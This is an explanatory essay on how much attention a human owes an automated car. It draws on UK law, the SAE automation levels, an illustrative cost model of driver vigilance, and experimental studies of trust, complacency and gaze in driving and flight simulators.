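# Vigilance and trust in automated driving: how much attention should a human supervisor owe?

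## What is the person in an automated car expected to do?

Automated driving hands some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle to software, sensors and motors. Simple forms have been on sale for decades. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, keeps a chosen gap to the car ahead while the driver steers. Newer systems steer as well, and the most capable complete whole trips with nobody at the wheel. Between these extremes, the person's job has become hard to describe. Some systems are safe only if that person watches the road the whole time, while others need someone who can take the wheel when the car gives a signal. Engineers, psychologists and lawmakers have all tried to say how much attention each type of system requires. Whether the requirement should fall as a system proves itself, as seems natural, depends a good deal on what "attention" and "trust" mean.

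### One journey in three cars

A woman drives forty miles along a British motorway on a wet afternoon. Traffic slows to a crawl for ten minutes, roadworks close her lane further on, and she leaves at the junction nearest home.

Her first car has driver assistance. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but she remains the legal driver throughout, as a *supervising driver*. Under the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which creates Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles, a driver who uses assistance must always monitor the driving and be ready to intervene. She can take her feet off the pedals but cannot read a book, because only she can correct the car if it follows the old lane markings towards the cones.

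Suppose her second car has a feature that the government has authorised as self-driving on motorways. When she switches it on, she stops being the driver and becomes the *user-in-charge*, a person in a position to take the controls but not using them. She need not watch the road. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation paper from the two bodies whose proposals led to the Act, gave watching a film and reading emails as examples of what a user-in-charge could lawfully do. According to the explanatory notes, however, she must be awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, and the ban on mobile phones still applies, so she would presumably have to read her emails on the car's own screen. She also keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

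As this second car nears the roadworks, it issues a *transition demand*, a signal that she must take control within a set period. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must set requirements meant to ensure that the period is long enough for her to prepare, that the car drives safely in the meantime, and that it copes safely if she never responds.

Her third car has a *no-user-in-charge* feature that covers the whole trip, so she is a passenger. She could sleep, sit in the back, or send the car home without her. A licensed organisation, called the operator, oversees the journey. In their joint final report of January 2022, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales explained that the operator's staff answer alerts from the vehicle and deal with collisions, but do not watch the road for it. They reasoned that if a system needed someone to watch the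 road, that person would be driving the car remotely.

### How the roles line up with the engineers' levels

Most writing on automated driving uses a different scheme, the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers. The scheme is based on the *dynamic driving task*, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed, while the driver supervises it and does the rest of the watching and responding. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a plain-English chart of the levels, states that this person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

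At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its *operational design domain*, the conditions it was designed for, such as dense motorway traffic, but a "fallback-ready user" must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its domain because it can bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself when something fails. Levels 0 and 1 automate less than the three cars above, and a Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions.

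| Role | Usual level | Engineers' name for the person | If the person does nothing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | 2 | Driver | The error may go uncorrected, though some cars brake to a stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising |
| User-in-charge | 3, sometimes 4 | Fallback-ready user at Level 3, passenger at Level 4 | The vehicle must deal safely with the unanswered transition demand |
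| Nobody in charge on board | 4 or 5 | Passenger, if anyone is aboard | The question does not arise: the vehicle stops itself and the operator's staff respond |

The two schemes match only loosely, partly because they have different purposes. A level records what the designers intended. The standard describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", and the Commissions quoted a passage from it stating that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. A regulator deciding whether a person may stop watching the road needs evidence that the car drives safely when she does. The Commissions therefore declined to tie their tests to any level. During consultation, they had also found that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered.

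At Level 3, SAE International expects the fallback-ready user to notice when a burst tyre pulls the car hard to one side and to steer it onto the shoulder, whether or not the system issues a request. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had "grave reservations" about this in 2020. Somebody engrossed in a film has little idea of what is around her, and even drivers who are concentrating often panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. A duty to respond to loud noises would also exclude deaf drivers and stop users from playing loud music. The Commissions proposed instead that a self-driving car must be safe enough even if its user responds only to a clear and timely transition demand, and they kept that position in their final report. A Level 3 system that relies on its user to handle a burst tyre would not meet this standard.

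At Level 4 the mismatch is reversed. While a Level 4 feature that works only on motorways is running, SAE International classes the person in the driving seat as a passenger with no part in operating the vehicle, since the car can stop safely without her. British law could well treat the same person as a user-in-charge, who may not doze as a passenger might. The explanatory notes give a "motorway chauffeur system" as their example of a feature that needs a responsible human aboard, because somebody has to drive the rest of the way. How much attention a person owes the system therefore depends on the journey as well as on what the system can do by itself.

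### The role comes with the feature

In both schemes, the person's role depends on which feature is running rather than on the car as a whole. SAE International describes a single vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 1 lane centring and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. The Commissions imagined a car whose motorway feature needs a user-in-charge and whose valet parking feature does not. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an authorisation must specify for each feature whether it needs a user-in-charge, where it works, and how it switches on and off. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one is on at any moment.

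In a car with all of these features, the woman's role changes several times over the forty miles. She drives to the motorway herself, then switches on the driver assistance at 70 miles an hour and supervises it. In the jam a self-driving feature becomes available, and for ten minutes she is a user-in-charge catching up on messages. When the traffic clears, the car issues a transition demand and she takes the wheel. A minute later she turns the assistance back on and has to watch the road, even though the car steers itself much as it did when she was reading. At the end of the trip she gets out and the car parks with nobody aboard.

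Her duties have changed several times within the hour, and she could tell little about these changes from the way the car moved. If she mistakes one feature for another, an error known as *mode confusion*, she will misjudge what she has to do. Her behaviour does not change her role either. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job.

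### What the words mean

*Vigilance* is sustained watching for rare events that need a response. A supervising driver is vigilant when she keeps watching for the one stationary lorry that her car will not brake for. SAE International notes that ordinary drivers sample the road often enough to drive competently while also reading signs and tuning the radio, so vigilance does not require staring at the road.

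*Receptivity* means being awake and able to notice and respond to a signal without watching for it. The standard compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having monitored the phone. A user-in-charge absorbed in a film is receptive if she notices her seat vibrating and responds. If the glass falls out of a wing mirror and the car drives on unaffected, she may well miss it, and the engineers don't consider that a failing.

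*Trust* is a person's confidence that the system will drive safely. Walker, Forster and colleagues stress in their review *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that it is subjective. A commuter who feels sure that the car will hold its lane round the next bend trusts it, whether or not she is right. *Trustworthiness* is how safely the system actually drives in given conditions. Its lane-keeping might deserve her confidence on a dry road but very little of it in heavy spray.

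Drivers can come to trust a system more without the system becoming more trustworthy. Walker and colleagues describe a road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Walker and colleagues give no indication that the cruise control itself improved. The drivers were learning about it, which may have brought their trust closer to what the system could do, but they tended to forget limitations that they never encountered on the road.

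*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, as when a commuter relaxes a little on a dry road and grips the wheel in spray. Walker and colleagues think designers should aim for this rather than for as much trust as possible. They also think distance is a poor measure of experience, because a driver can cover thousands of miles of gentle bends and still be inexperienced in other conditions.

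*Reliance* is what a person does because of trust, such as looking away or leaving the system on. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, and Walker and colleagues mention workload and time pressure among the other influences. A driver who trusts her car's steering may still turn it off because she likes to drive. Another who doubts it may leave it on because a child is crying in the back, so an observer cannot tell how much a driver trusts the system just from seeing it running.

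*Dependency* can mean how much a person has come to need the system in order to drive, or how much the system's safety depends on a person. Someone who has let her car handle the motorway for five years and now dreads driving on it herself is dependent in the first sense.

The British debate over automated lane keeping, which drives a car in slow motorway traffic, provides an example of the second. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, an industry body, pointed out that the UN rules for these systems did not explicitly require them to detect emergency vehicles, and it wanted the person in the driving seat to remain vigilant to "extraordinary external conditions". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded that some of these systems might rely on that person to notice a police car even when the system had not issued a transition demand. The occupant of such a car would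 be allowed to look at messages, but the car's safety would still depend partly on her looking up from them.

A person can depend on an automated car without the car's safety depending on her, and the reverse is also possible. A passenger who cannot drive may depend entirely on a no-user-in-charge taxi, but she plays no part in keeping it safe. A keen driver can easily do without her lane-keeping feature, yet she must supervise it constantly when she uses it. The worrying combination is a driver who is badly out of practice and a car that is safe only with her help.

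### The argument and its two readings

The argument is that the attention demanded of the person should fall as trust in the system rises. It assumes that a system that has earned little trust needs a watchful human, one that has earned more needs less watching, and one that has earned full trust needs none. This is a reconstruction from ideas that appear separately in research on trust and in road-traffic law.

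As a prediction, this means that people will relax as they gain confidence, whatever the rules require. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought there was robust research behind a similar claim, that people who use a machine for a while without incident tend to become over-confident and then rely on it even when told that it is not safe to do so. Parliament took the danger seriously enough to create offences for businesses whose marketing could confuse drivers into thinking they need not watch the road.

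As a recommendation, the argument is that the rules should let people relax as trust in the system grows. "Trust" here has to mean something much closer to trustworthiness, backed by evidence, because a driver's feeling of safety gives a regulator no reason to excuse her from watching.

"Earned trust" can mean confidence that has grown or safety that somebody has demonstrated, so it is easy to confuse the prediction that drivers will pay less attention with the recommendation that they be allowed to. Yet evidence for the prediction does little to support the recommendation, and may count against it. If supervising drivers watch the road less as their confidence builds, that is a problem for driver assistance, which still needs their attention. It might justify cameras that check where drivers are looking, but hardly a lighter duty. The recommendation could also be sound even if the prediction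 failed. A nervous user-in-charge who watches every mile of motorway does no harm, though she gets little benefit from the car. Similarly, Walker and colleagues think too much trust can cause serious safety problems at lower levels of automation, while the main risk at higher levels is the milder one that people will not use a system that deserves their confidence.

The middle step of the argument also fits the three roles less neatly than it seems to. None of the roles requires a moderate amount of watching, although "less watching" suggests a sliding scale. The supervising driver has to watch the road. The user-in-charge does not, but she owes receptivity, which is a different capacity from vigilance. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission called the step from human driving to self-driving a "conceptual leap". Anyone who defends the argument has to say either that a few large steps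 are good enough, or that there should be a role between them, and then explain what partly watching a motorway would involve.

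## Why might the attention demanded depend on how far the system is trusted?

A supervising driver who watches the motorway for an hour cannot answer messages during that time, and she gets home more tired than a passenger would. In return, she may catch a failure, such as the car following old lane markings towards traffic cones. The less often the system fails, the less harm an hour of watching prevents, and beyond some point the watching would seem not to be worth her while.

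These steps concern how often the system actually fails, which is a matter of its trustworthiness. Trust matters because the driver does not know the failure rate and has to act on her impression of it.

### From control rooms to cars

Engineers had a version of this reasoning well before cars could steer themselves. It grew out of the study of *supervisory control*, in which a person oversees an automatic process, such as a chemical plant or an autopilot, and steps in when it goes wrong. Lee and See reviewed this work in *Trust in automation* (2004) and credited Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with machines, as it shapes how they deal with each other.

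Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, trace the standard of calibrated trust to Bonnie Muir, who developed the idea in the 1980s. In later experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, Muir and Neville Moray found that people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

Psychologists often call such behaviour *complacency*. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word in 2000. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations, quotes their view that to use it is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with a dozen gauges cannot look at them all at once, so she can miss a failure even if she follows a sensible schedule of checks. Missing one does not prove that she checked too seldom. According to Lee and See, Moray also suggested that operators monitor *eutactically*, meaning that they balance the burden of looking against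 the probability of a failure. On this view, someone who checks a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one may be doing her job well.

However, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates that the best pattern of looking is the same regardless of how reliable the automation is. Its model assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but improved over time, which the paper considers inconsistent with complacency. The paper therefore supports Moray and Inagaki's doubts about the label but contradicts the premise that a more reliable system needs fewer looks. Whether that premise holds depends on how failures,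 penalties and attention are related, which a small model makes easier to see.

### A worked illustration

Suppose that a car's system sometimes fails in a way that a person has to notice and put right for herself. For every 1,000 miles, let λ be the expected number of such failures, and let L be the loss each time nobody catches one. The driver's attention, v, runs from 0, when she ignores the road, to 1, when she watches it as closely as she can. Full attention for 1,000 miles costs her k. The remaining quantity, a, measures how effective her attention is. The share of failures that slip past her is exp(−av), which drops quickly as she begins to pay attention and more slowly after that. The expected cost of the 1,000 miles is then

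λL·exp(−av) + kv

The first term is the harm from missed failures and the second is the cost of watching. It pays to watch a little more for as long as the extra attention prevents more harm than it costs. The two balance at

v* = ln(aλL/k)/a

with v* set to 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range.

The values here are arbitrary and do not describe any real car: a is 5, L is $1 million and k is $100, or about $6 an hour at 60 miles an hour. A fully attentive driver catches more than 99% of failures, and one who is half as attentive still catches about 92%.

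| Failures needing a human | Best attention (v*) | Share caught | Harm from missed failures per 1,000 miles | Cost of watching per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 miles | 1 | 99% | $67 | $100 |
| One in 1 million miles | 0.78 | 98% | $20 | $78 |
| One in 10 million miles | 0.32 | 80% | $20 | $32 |
| One in 50 million miles | 0 | None | $20 | $0 |
| One in 100 million miles | 0 | None | $10 | $0 |

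The driver's best level of attention falls slowly as the system becomes more reliable. A tenfold improvement, from one failure in a million miles to one in 10 million, lowers it by rather more than half. Each halving of the failure rate lowers it by about 0.14, where full attention is 1. The system has to become roughly 150 times more reliable for the best level to fall from full attention to none.

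The attention demanded also falls to zero while the system still fails occasionally. At one failure in 50 million miles, the first moment of watching saves only as much as it costs, and with any safer system it saves less than it costs. The failure rate at which the driver could stop watching depends heavily on the values chosen. If a missed failure cost $10 million instead of $1 million, some watching would be worthwhile until failures were as rare as one in 500 million miles.

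The harm from missed failures stays at $20 per 1,000 miles as the system improves from one failure in a million miles to one in 50 million, because the driver relaxes just enough to offset each improvement. Relaxing is reasonable, since the combined cost of harm and effort falls from $98 to $20. But the entire gain is a reduction in her effort, and a cyclist on the same road is no safer than before. A better system reduces crashes only after she has stopped watching.

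The illustration can also reproduce the sampling paper's result. In the illustration, full attention is best for any system that fails more often than about once in 340,000 miles, so the best level of attention is the same for a poor system and a much better one if both are in that range. Laboratory experiments may also be in that range because they need failures to happen often enough to study, but the paper's result could have a different explanation.

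The middle rows of the table assume that a person can hold her attention at about a third of its maximum, which people may not be able to do. If she can only watch fully or not at all, she should watch fully until failures become rarer than about one in 10 million miles, and then stop. The attention required then drops in a single step instead of declining gradually, which is much closer to the legal difference between a supervising driver and a user-in-charge. Even when she need not watch, a user-in-charge would still need to be receptive to transition demands, since λ includes only failures the system does not announce.

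So far the driver has counted the whole loss, including the part that falls on others. Now suppose she counts only $300,000 of each $1 million. At one failure in 10 million miles, she chooses an attention level of 0.08 when 0.32 would be best. This saves her $24 of effort per 1,000 miles but raises the harm from missed failures from $20 to $67, because she catches a third of them instead of four-fifths. She also stops watching at one failure in 15 million miles, though the full loss would justify watching a much safer car. This is a reason for a legal duty to watch, even for a driver who knows exactly how safe her car is.

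### When fewer failures leave as much to catch

Fewer failures make attention less valuable only if the remaining failures resemble the ones that were eliminated. Walker and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the human operator's contribution becomes more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced. This could happen, for example, if engineers fix the common and simple faults first. In the illustration, the best level of attention depends on the product of λ and L, so if failures become ten times rarer but each remaining one does ten times as much harm, the driver should watch exactly as much as before.

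The remaining failures may also be harder to spot or correct, which lowers a. If a falls from 5 to 2, the driver of a car that fails once in a million miles should go from 0.78 to full attention. But as the car becomes more reliable, she should also stop watching sooner, at one failure in 20 million miles, because her attention achieves too little to be worth the effort. A regulator who knew only the failure rate could not tell which of these adjustments to make.

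Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly along the road. Suppose a system almost never fails on nine-tenths of its miles and fails once in a million miles on the rest, for an average of one failure in 10 million miles. Keeping attention at 0.32 throughout costs $52 per 1,000 miles in harm and effort combined. Ignoring the easy miles and keeping attention at 0.78 on the difficult ones costs about $10. With these numbers, knowing where the system is weak saves far more than adjusting attention to its average record. The woman on the wet motorway would do best to concentrate on the roadworks, if she knows they are coming.

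### What a driver's trust should track

Lee and See use *calibration* to mean how well a person's trust matches a system's capability. People who trust a system too much, which Lee and See call overtrust, tend to misuse it by relying on it where they should not. People who trust it too little leave a capable system unused. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes one level of capability from another. A driver who feels equally comfortable in a car that fails once in a million miles and in one that fails once in 10 million has poor resolution, because the two cars require very different amounts of attention.

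*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity may be confident that her car will hold its lane but doubt that it will brake for a stationary lorry. With high temporal specificity, her confidence drops as the spray thickens and recovers when the road dries. Someone can therefore have about the right amount of trust over a year's driving and still have far too much when approaching roadworks. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

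The illustration suggests that overtrust does more damage than distrust of the same size. Suppose the system fails once in a million miles but the driver believes it fails once in 10 million. She watches at 0.32 instead of 0.78, which saves $46 of effort per 1,000 miles but raises the harm from missed failures from $20 to $200. Everyone together is $134 worse off. If the system fails once in 10 million miles and she believes it fails once in a million, she wastes $46 of effort and reduces the harm from $20 to $2, a net loss of $28. These sums depend on the made-up values. The imbalance arises because missed failures multiply as her attention drops, while effort rises only in proportion to attention.

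### Luck and persuasion

A driver learns little about rare failures from her own experience. If she drives 10,000 miles a year for ten years in a car whose system fails at random once in a million miles, she has about a 90% chance of never seeing a failure. In a car that fails once in 10 million miles, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a failure is therefore almost as likely in the worse car as in the better one. She may be sincerely confident in the system after those years, but she has mostly learned that she was lucky or that failures are not very common.

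It is also hard for her to notice her mistake. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, define over-trust as trusting the system with a driving task it cannot handle. They point out that nobody in the car can observe this directly while it is happening. The driver does not fully know the system's limits, and the system cannot measure her state of mind. She can compare what she believed with what the car did, but usually only afterwards.

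Watching less can then keep a driver from correcting the mistake. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor automation less often when they trust it, so their trust may keep growing even if the automation occasionally makes errors. Walker and colleagues similarly suggest that reading or watching films can hinder calibration because it keeps drivers from observing what the system does. In the model above, attention has value only for the failures it catches, but a driver who sees her car hesitate at a faded lane marking also learns something about how much to watch next time. That gives her a reason to keep her attention above v* in the first months with a new system.

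Confidence can also come from other people. According to Walker and colleagues, drivers form expectations from the media and from people they know before they first use a system. People normally respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in an experiment reported by Lee and See, a rumour that false alarms were less frequent than they really were counteracted this effect. In other studies they review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout encouraged trust in a computer interface. More realistic images increased people's trust in a target-detection aid and their reliance on its cues.

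None of these experiments tested car advertising, and a person judging a web page has less at stake than a driver. They do show that presentation and hearsay can change how much people trust a system without any change in what it can do. A confident advertisement, or a display that shows the surrounding traffic in sharp detail, could plausibly do the same in a car. If an advertisement persuaded a driver that failures were ten times rarer than they are, she would be making the $134 mistake, which the argument does not justify.

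### Why confidence still matters

A defender of the argument can accept this and still insist on measuring confidence, because people act on the risk they perceive. Liu and Hiraoka build their account of driving on this point, borrowing from *risk homeostasis theory*, according to which a driver compares the risk she perceives with the risk she is willing to accept, and drives less carefully if the perceived risk is lower. In their model, trust in the automation is a factor in that comparison. The formula for v* should therefore use the true failure rate to work out how much a driver ought to watch, but to guess how much she will watch, it would be better to use the rate she believes.

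Laboratory evidence gives this reply some support. Lee and See describe an analysis by Lee and Moray in which a fault affects trust gradually, most strongly at first and less as time passes. The resulting equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how people relied on the automation. Because the response is gradual, trust can lag behind changes in the system. If a software update made a car better or worse overnight, its driver might carry on for some time as if nothing had changed.

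In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people online videos of an automated car meeting a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. The viewers rated their trust in the car on a seven-point scale and said whether they would take over. The team used the answers to build a model in which people with less trust are more likely to take control, and then used the model to choose a route. In the route-planning scenario, the car could handle every incident safely but the driver did not know this, so the takeovers in the model reflected doubt about the car rather than a need for human control.

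The team then tested 22 people in a driving simulator, 11 on this route and 11 on one planned without regard to trust. Those on the trust-based route generally gave more positive answers in a survey afterwards. This is modest evidence, because people watching the videos only imagined themselves at the wheel, and the survey measured how people felt about the drive. Taking control is also different from watching the road, since a driver could leave the system engaged for an hour while watching it closely.

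The prediction also risks being circular. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that many behavioural measures of trust assume that people who trust a system will oversee it less. A researcher who uses reduced oversight as a sign of trust cannot also present it as an effect of trust. Testing the prediction requires a measure of trust that is separate from the behaviour, such as a questionnaire given before the drive.

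A generally trusting temperament does not predict neglect either. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system. A driver's confidence in a particular car on a particular road is probably what matters for predicting neglect, but how much that confidence changes where real drivers look has to be measured.

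### Care by the driver and care by the manufacturer

The calculation takes the failure rate as fixed, but the manufacturer can lower it by spending more on sensors and testing. Economists who study accident law call this a problem of *bilateral care*, because the manufacturer and the supervisor can each reduce the risk, and each will be tempted to leave the work to the other. How much each does depends partly on who pays when a failure causes an accident.

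If the driver pays for all the harm from crashes, she has good reason to watch the right amount, as long as she knows the failure rate. But the manufacturer then pays nothing for crashes and will improve the system only as far as buyers reward it. Buyers who cannot tell a car that fails once in a million miles from one that fails once in 10 million will not pay much extra for the better one. If instead the manufacturer pays for all the harm, and compensation leaves the driver no worse off after a crash, she has no reason to watch. At one failure in a million miles, the harm would then be $1,000 per 1,000 miles, compared with $20 when she watches the right amount. Real drivers would do better than this because money does not make a person indifferent to being injured.

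Splitting the loss does not solve the problem. If the driver counts only $300,000 and the manufacturer has to pay the other $700,000, she still relaxes as the system improves. She misses about one failure every 15 million miles, whether the system fails once in a million miles or once in 10 million. The manufacturer could therefore make its system ten times more reliable and still pay the same compensation.

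A common proposal in the economics of accidents is to set a standard of care for one party and make the other liable when that standard is met. Under this rule, the driver would bear the loss if she watched less than the duty required, and the manufacturer would bear it otherwise. This requires a way to establish afterwards how attentive she was. If the rule worked, and the duty stayed the same while the system became ten times safer, the driver would miss a tenth as many failures and the manufacturer's bill would fall too.

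If the duty to watch fell automatically with the failure rate, that incentive would weaken, since the driver would again relax enough to cancel the improvement. But if the duty never fell, she would have no reason to pay more for a more reliable car. In the illustration, going from one failure in a million miles to one in 10 million would save her effort worth $46 per 1,000 miles, and she might well pay more for a car that offered this if the law let her watch less closely.

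## Do drivers watch the road less as they come to trust the system?

To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to follow drivers for months, regularly ask how much they trust their cars, record where they look, and account for changes in traffic, weather and software. Most studies do only part of this. Simulator experiments can track trust from minute to minute but end within an hour or two. Studies on ordinary roads can last for weeks but tend to record what drivers do rather than how much they trust the car.

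### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants did the tracking by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. In one condition, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. In the other, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

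After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, they did it very well, regardless of the routine's reliability.

This supports the prediction less directly than the word "complacency" suggests. The main comparison was between steady and changing automation rather than good and bad, and the steady condition included routines that were consistently poor. The effect also appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. A supervising driver doesn't have to manage fuel, but she can take on a competing task at any time by picking up her phone. Whether she could keep watching for hours without a competing task is a separate question about vigilance.

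Other experiments come closer to the prediction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures the tendency toward complacency, describes one in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working by hand. In another, people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not cure it.

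Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to all these counts of missed failures. The counts alone cannot show that people checked too seldom. A researcher also has to know where they were looking.

Even then, a person can look at a display while thinking about something else. Researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, expected reliable automation to make people complacent and their minds wander more. They tested this on 16 volunteers from their own staff and reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. With so few people, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that confidence in a machine explains every lapse of attention.

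### Where drivers look

Hergeth and colleagues (2016) used drivers' gaze as a measure of trust. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) summarise the result in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Among drivers busy with another task, those who trusted the automation more checked on it less often. Trust dropped sharply after the car's first request for the driver to take over, then rose again by the eighth.

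Such a correlation cannot show that trust makes people look away, since a relaxed person might both trust the car and neglect the road. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, tried to change trust directly by varying the information the car gave its driver. Thirty people, with an average age of 26, each completed three ten-minute drives in a simulator. The car held its lane and a speed of 70 miles an hour but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. As it drove, they searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among letter Os. They earned a point for each completed search, and the highest scorers won cash, but they lost 15 points for getting too close to a stopped vehicle and 25 for hitting one or forcing the car into an emergency stop.

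On one drive the car gave no messages. On another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". On the third it added an instruction, either to take control or to do nothing.

| Average for 30 drivers | No message | Announcement | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (questionnaire score) | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time before taking control | 9.1 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
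| Distance from the stopped car when changing lane | 97 metres | 130 metres | 85 metres |

With messages, drivers trusted the car more and spent about a third less time looking at the road, as predicted. But the messages also reduced the need to look for obstacles, because a driver could expect the car to announce them, however much she trusted its steering. The points for searching kept the time spent looking at the road low throughout. Even without messages, drivers looked at it less than a fifth of the time.

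The lower half of the table is harder to explain if trust is a single quantity. Drivers reported about the same trust whether they heard the announcement alone or with the instruction added, but they took control almost two seconds sooner with the announcement alone. Petersen and colleagues had treated waiting longer as a sign of trust, but a driver who hears that there is a stopped vehicle ahead, without hearing whether it is in her lane, may simply want to deal with it early.

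Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, compared drivers who already differed in trust. They recruited 48 drivers in Dalian, China, none of whom had used an automated vehicle, and split them into two equal groups by their scores on a trust questionnaire. Each driver spent half an hour in a simulator that drove itself along a monotonous motorway, while a tablet in the centre of the steering wheel played either a variety show or the news. Pictures of pedestrians appeared at random, and the drivers had to brake within 2.1 seconds.

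The more trusting group spent more time on the videos and missed more pedestrians. The difference was clearest early on. In the first ten minutes, the more trusting drivers looked at the road ahead for an average of 253 seconds and the others for 348 (the published figures appear to be in seconds). That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference over the whole half-hour was not significant. By the last ten minutes, the two groups braked for pedestrians about equally well.

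One possible reason is that the groups became more alike. Their trust scores still differed after the drive, but by less than before. The wary drivers, who reported a heavier mental workload than the others, may also have become bored. Drivers also spent less time looking ahead when the video was a variety show, which drew more of their attention than the news did.

Drivers who spent more time looking at the road braked in time for more pedestrians. After allowing for the driver's sex, time spent looking ahead accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how many pedestrians they braked for in time.

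### When confidence changes during a drive

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured trust and gaze together as conditions changed. Forty people used a simulated Level 3 system on 33 kilometres of motorway, with YouTube on a tablet. The experimenters asked them eight times per drive to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

On a sunny drive with a smooth system, average trust was 5.7, and the drivers spent 42% of their time looking at the video. On the next drive, it rained heavily, the car occasionally drifted towards the lane marking, and the experimenters told the drivers that half their payment depended on how well the drive went. Trust fell to 3.8 and time on the video to 27%. The drivers took manual control an average of 3.3 times, up from 1.3.

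These drivers were responding to the right things. If they relaxed in sunshine and looked up in rain because of trust, their trust was well calibrated. But it is hard to tell from this result how much trust affected their attention. Rain, drifting and money each give a driver a reason to look up, and she might do so even if her opinion of the system stayed the same.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved well into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve, whether it came early or late in the drive, and took a while to recover. The team analysed gaze minute by minute in the group with early swerves. Their monitoring rose when the car failed and fell about as quickly once it drove normally again, so for part of the drive they were back to watching their videos while still trusting the car less than before. Their monitoring did not change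 significantly from the beginning of the drive to the end.

Ebinger and colleagues note that earlier driving studies disagreed about whether trust and monitoring are related. Part of the disagreement may come from timing. A questionnaire at the end of a drive gives a single trust score, but how much a driver watches the road can change within minutes in response to a swerve, rain or a dull, straight stretch of road.

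### What people say and what they choose

Ayoub and colleagues found a different mismatch when they showed 42 university students short animated videos of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half of the students began with ten videos in which the car handled every hazard, and the other half began with ten in which it always failed. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each student completed all three accuracy levels on separate days. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would like to take over.

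Students' stated trust adjusted quickly to the car's performance. Those who had just watched ten failures rated their trust below 2 out of 7, but on the next video the average was between 3.3 and 3.9. Across the 20 videos, trust was higher when the car failed less often, and which ten videos students saw first did not significantly affect their overall trust score. However, the first ten videos continued to influence students' choices, while the car's current accuracy had no detectable effect on those choices.

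If drivers behave the same way, a bad first month could leave someone grabbing the wheel long after she says she trusts the car, and a good first month could leave her too relaxed after the car has started to fail. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because nobody was driving, the researchers did not record gaze, and the "behaviour" was an answer to a question.

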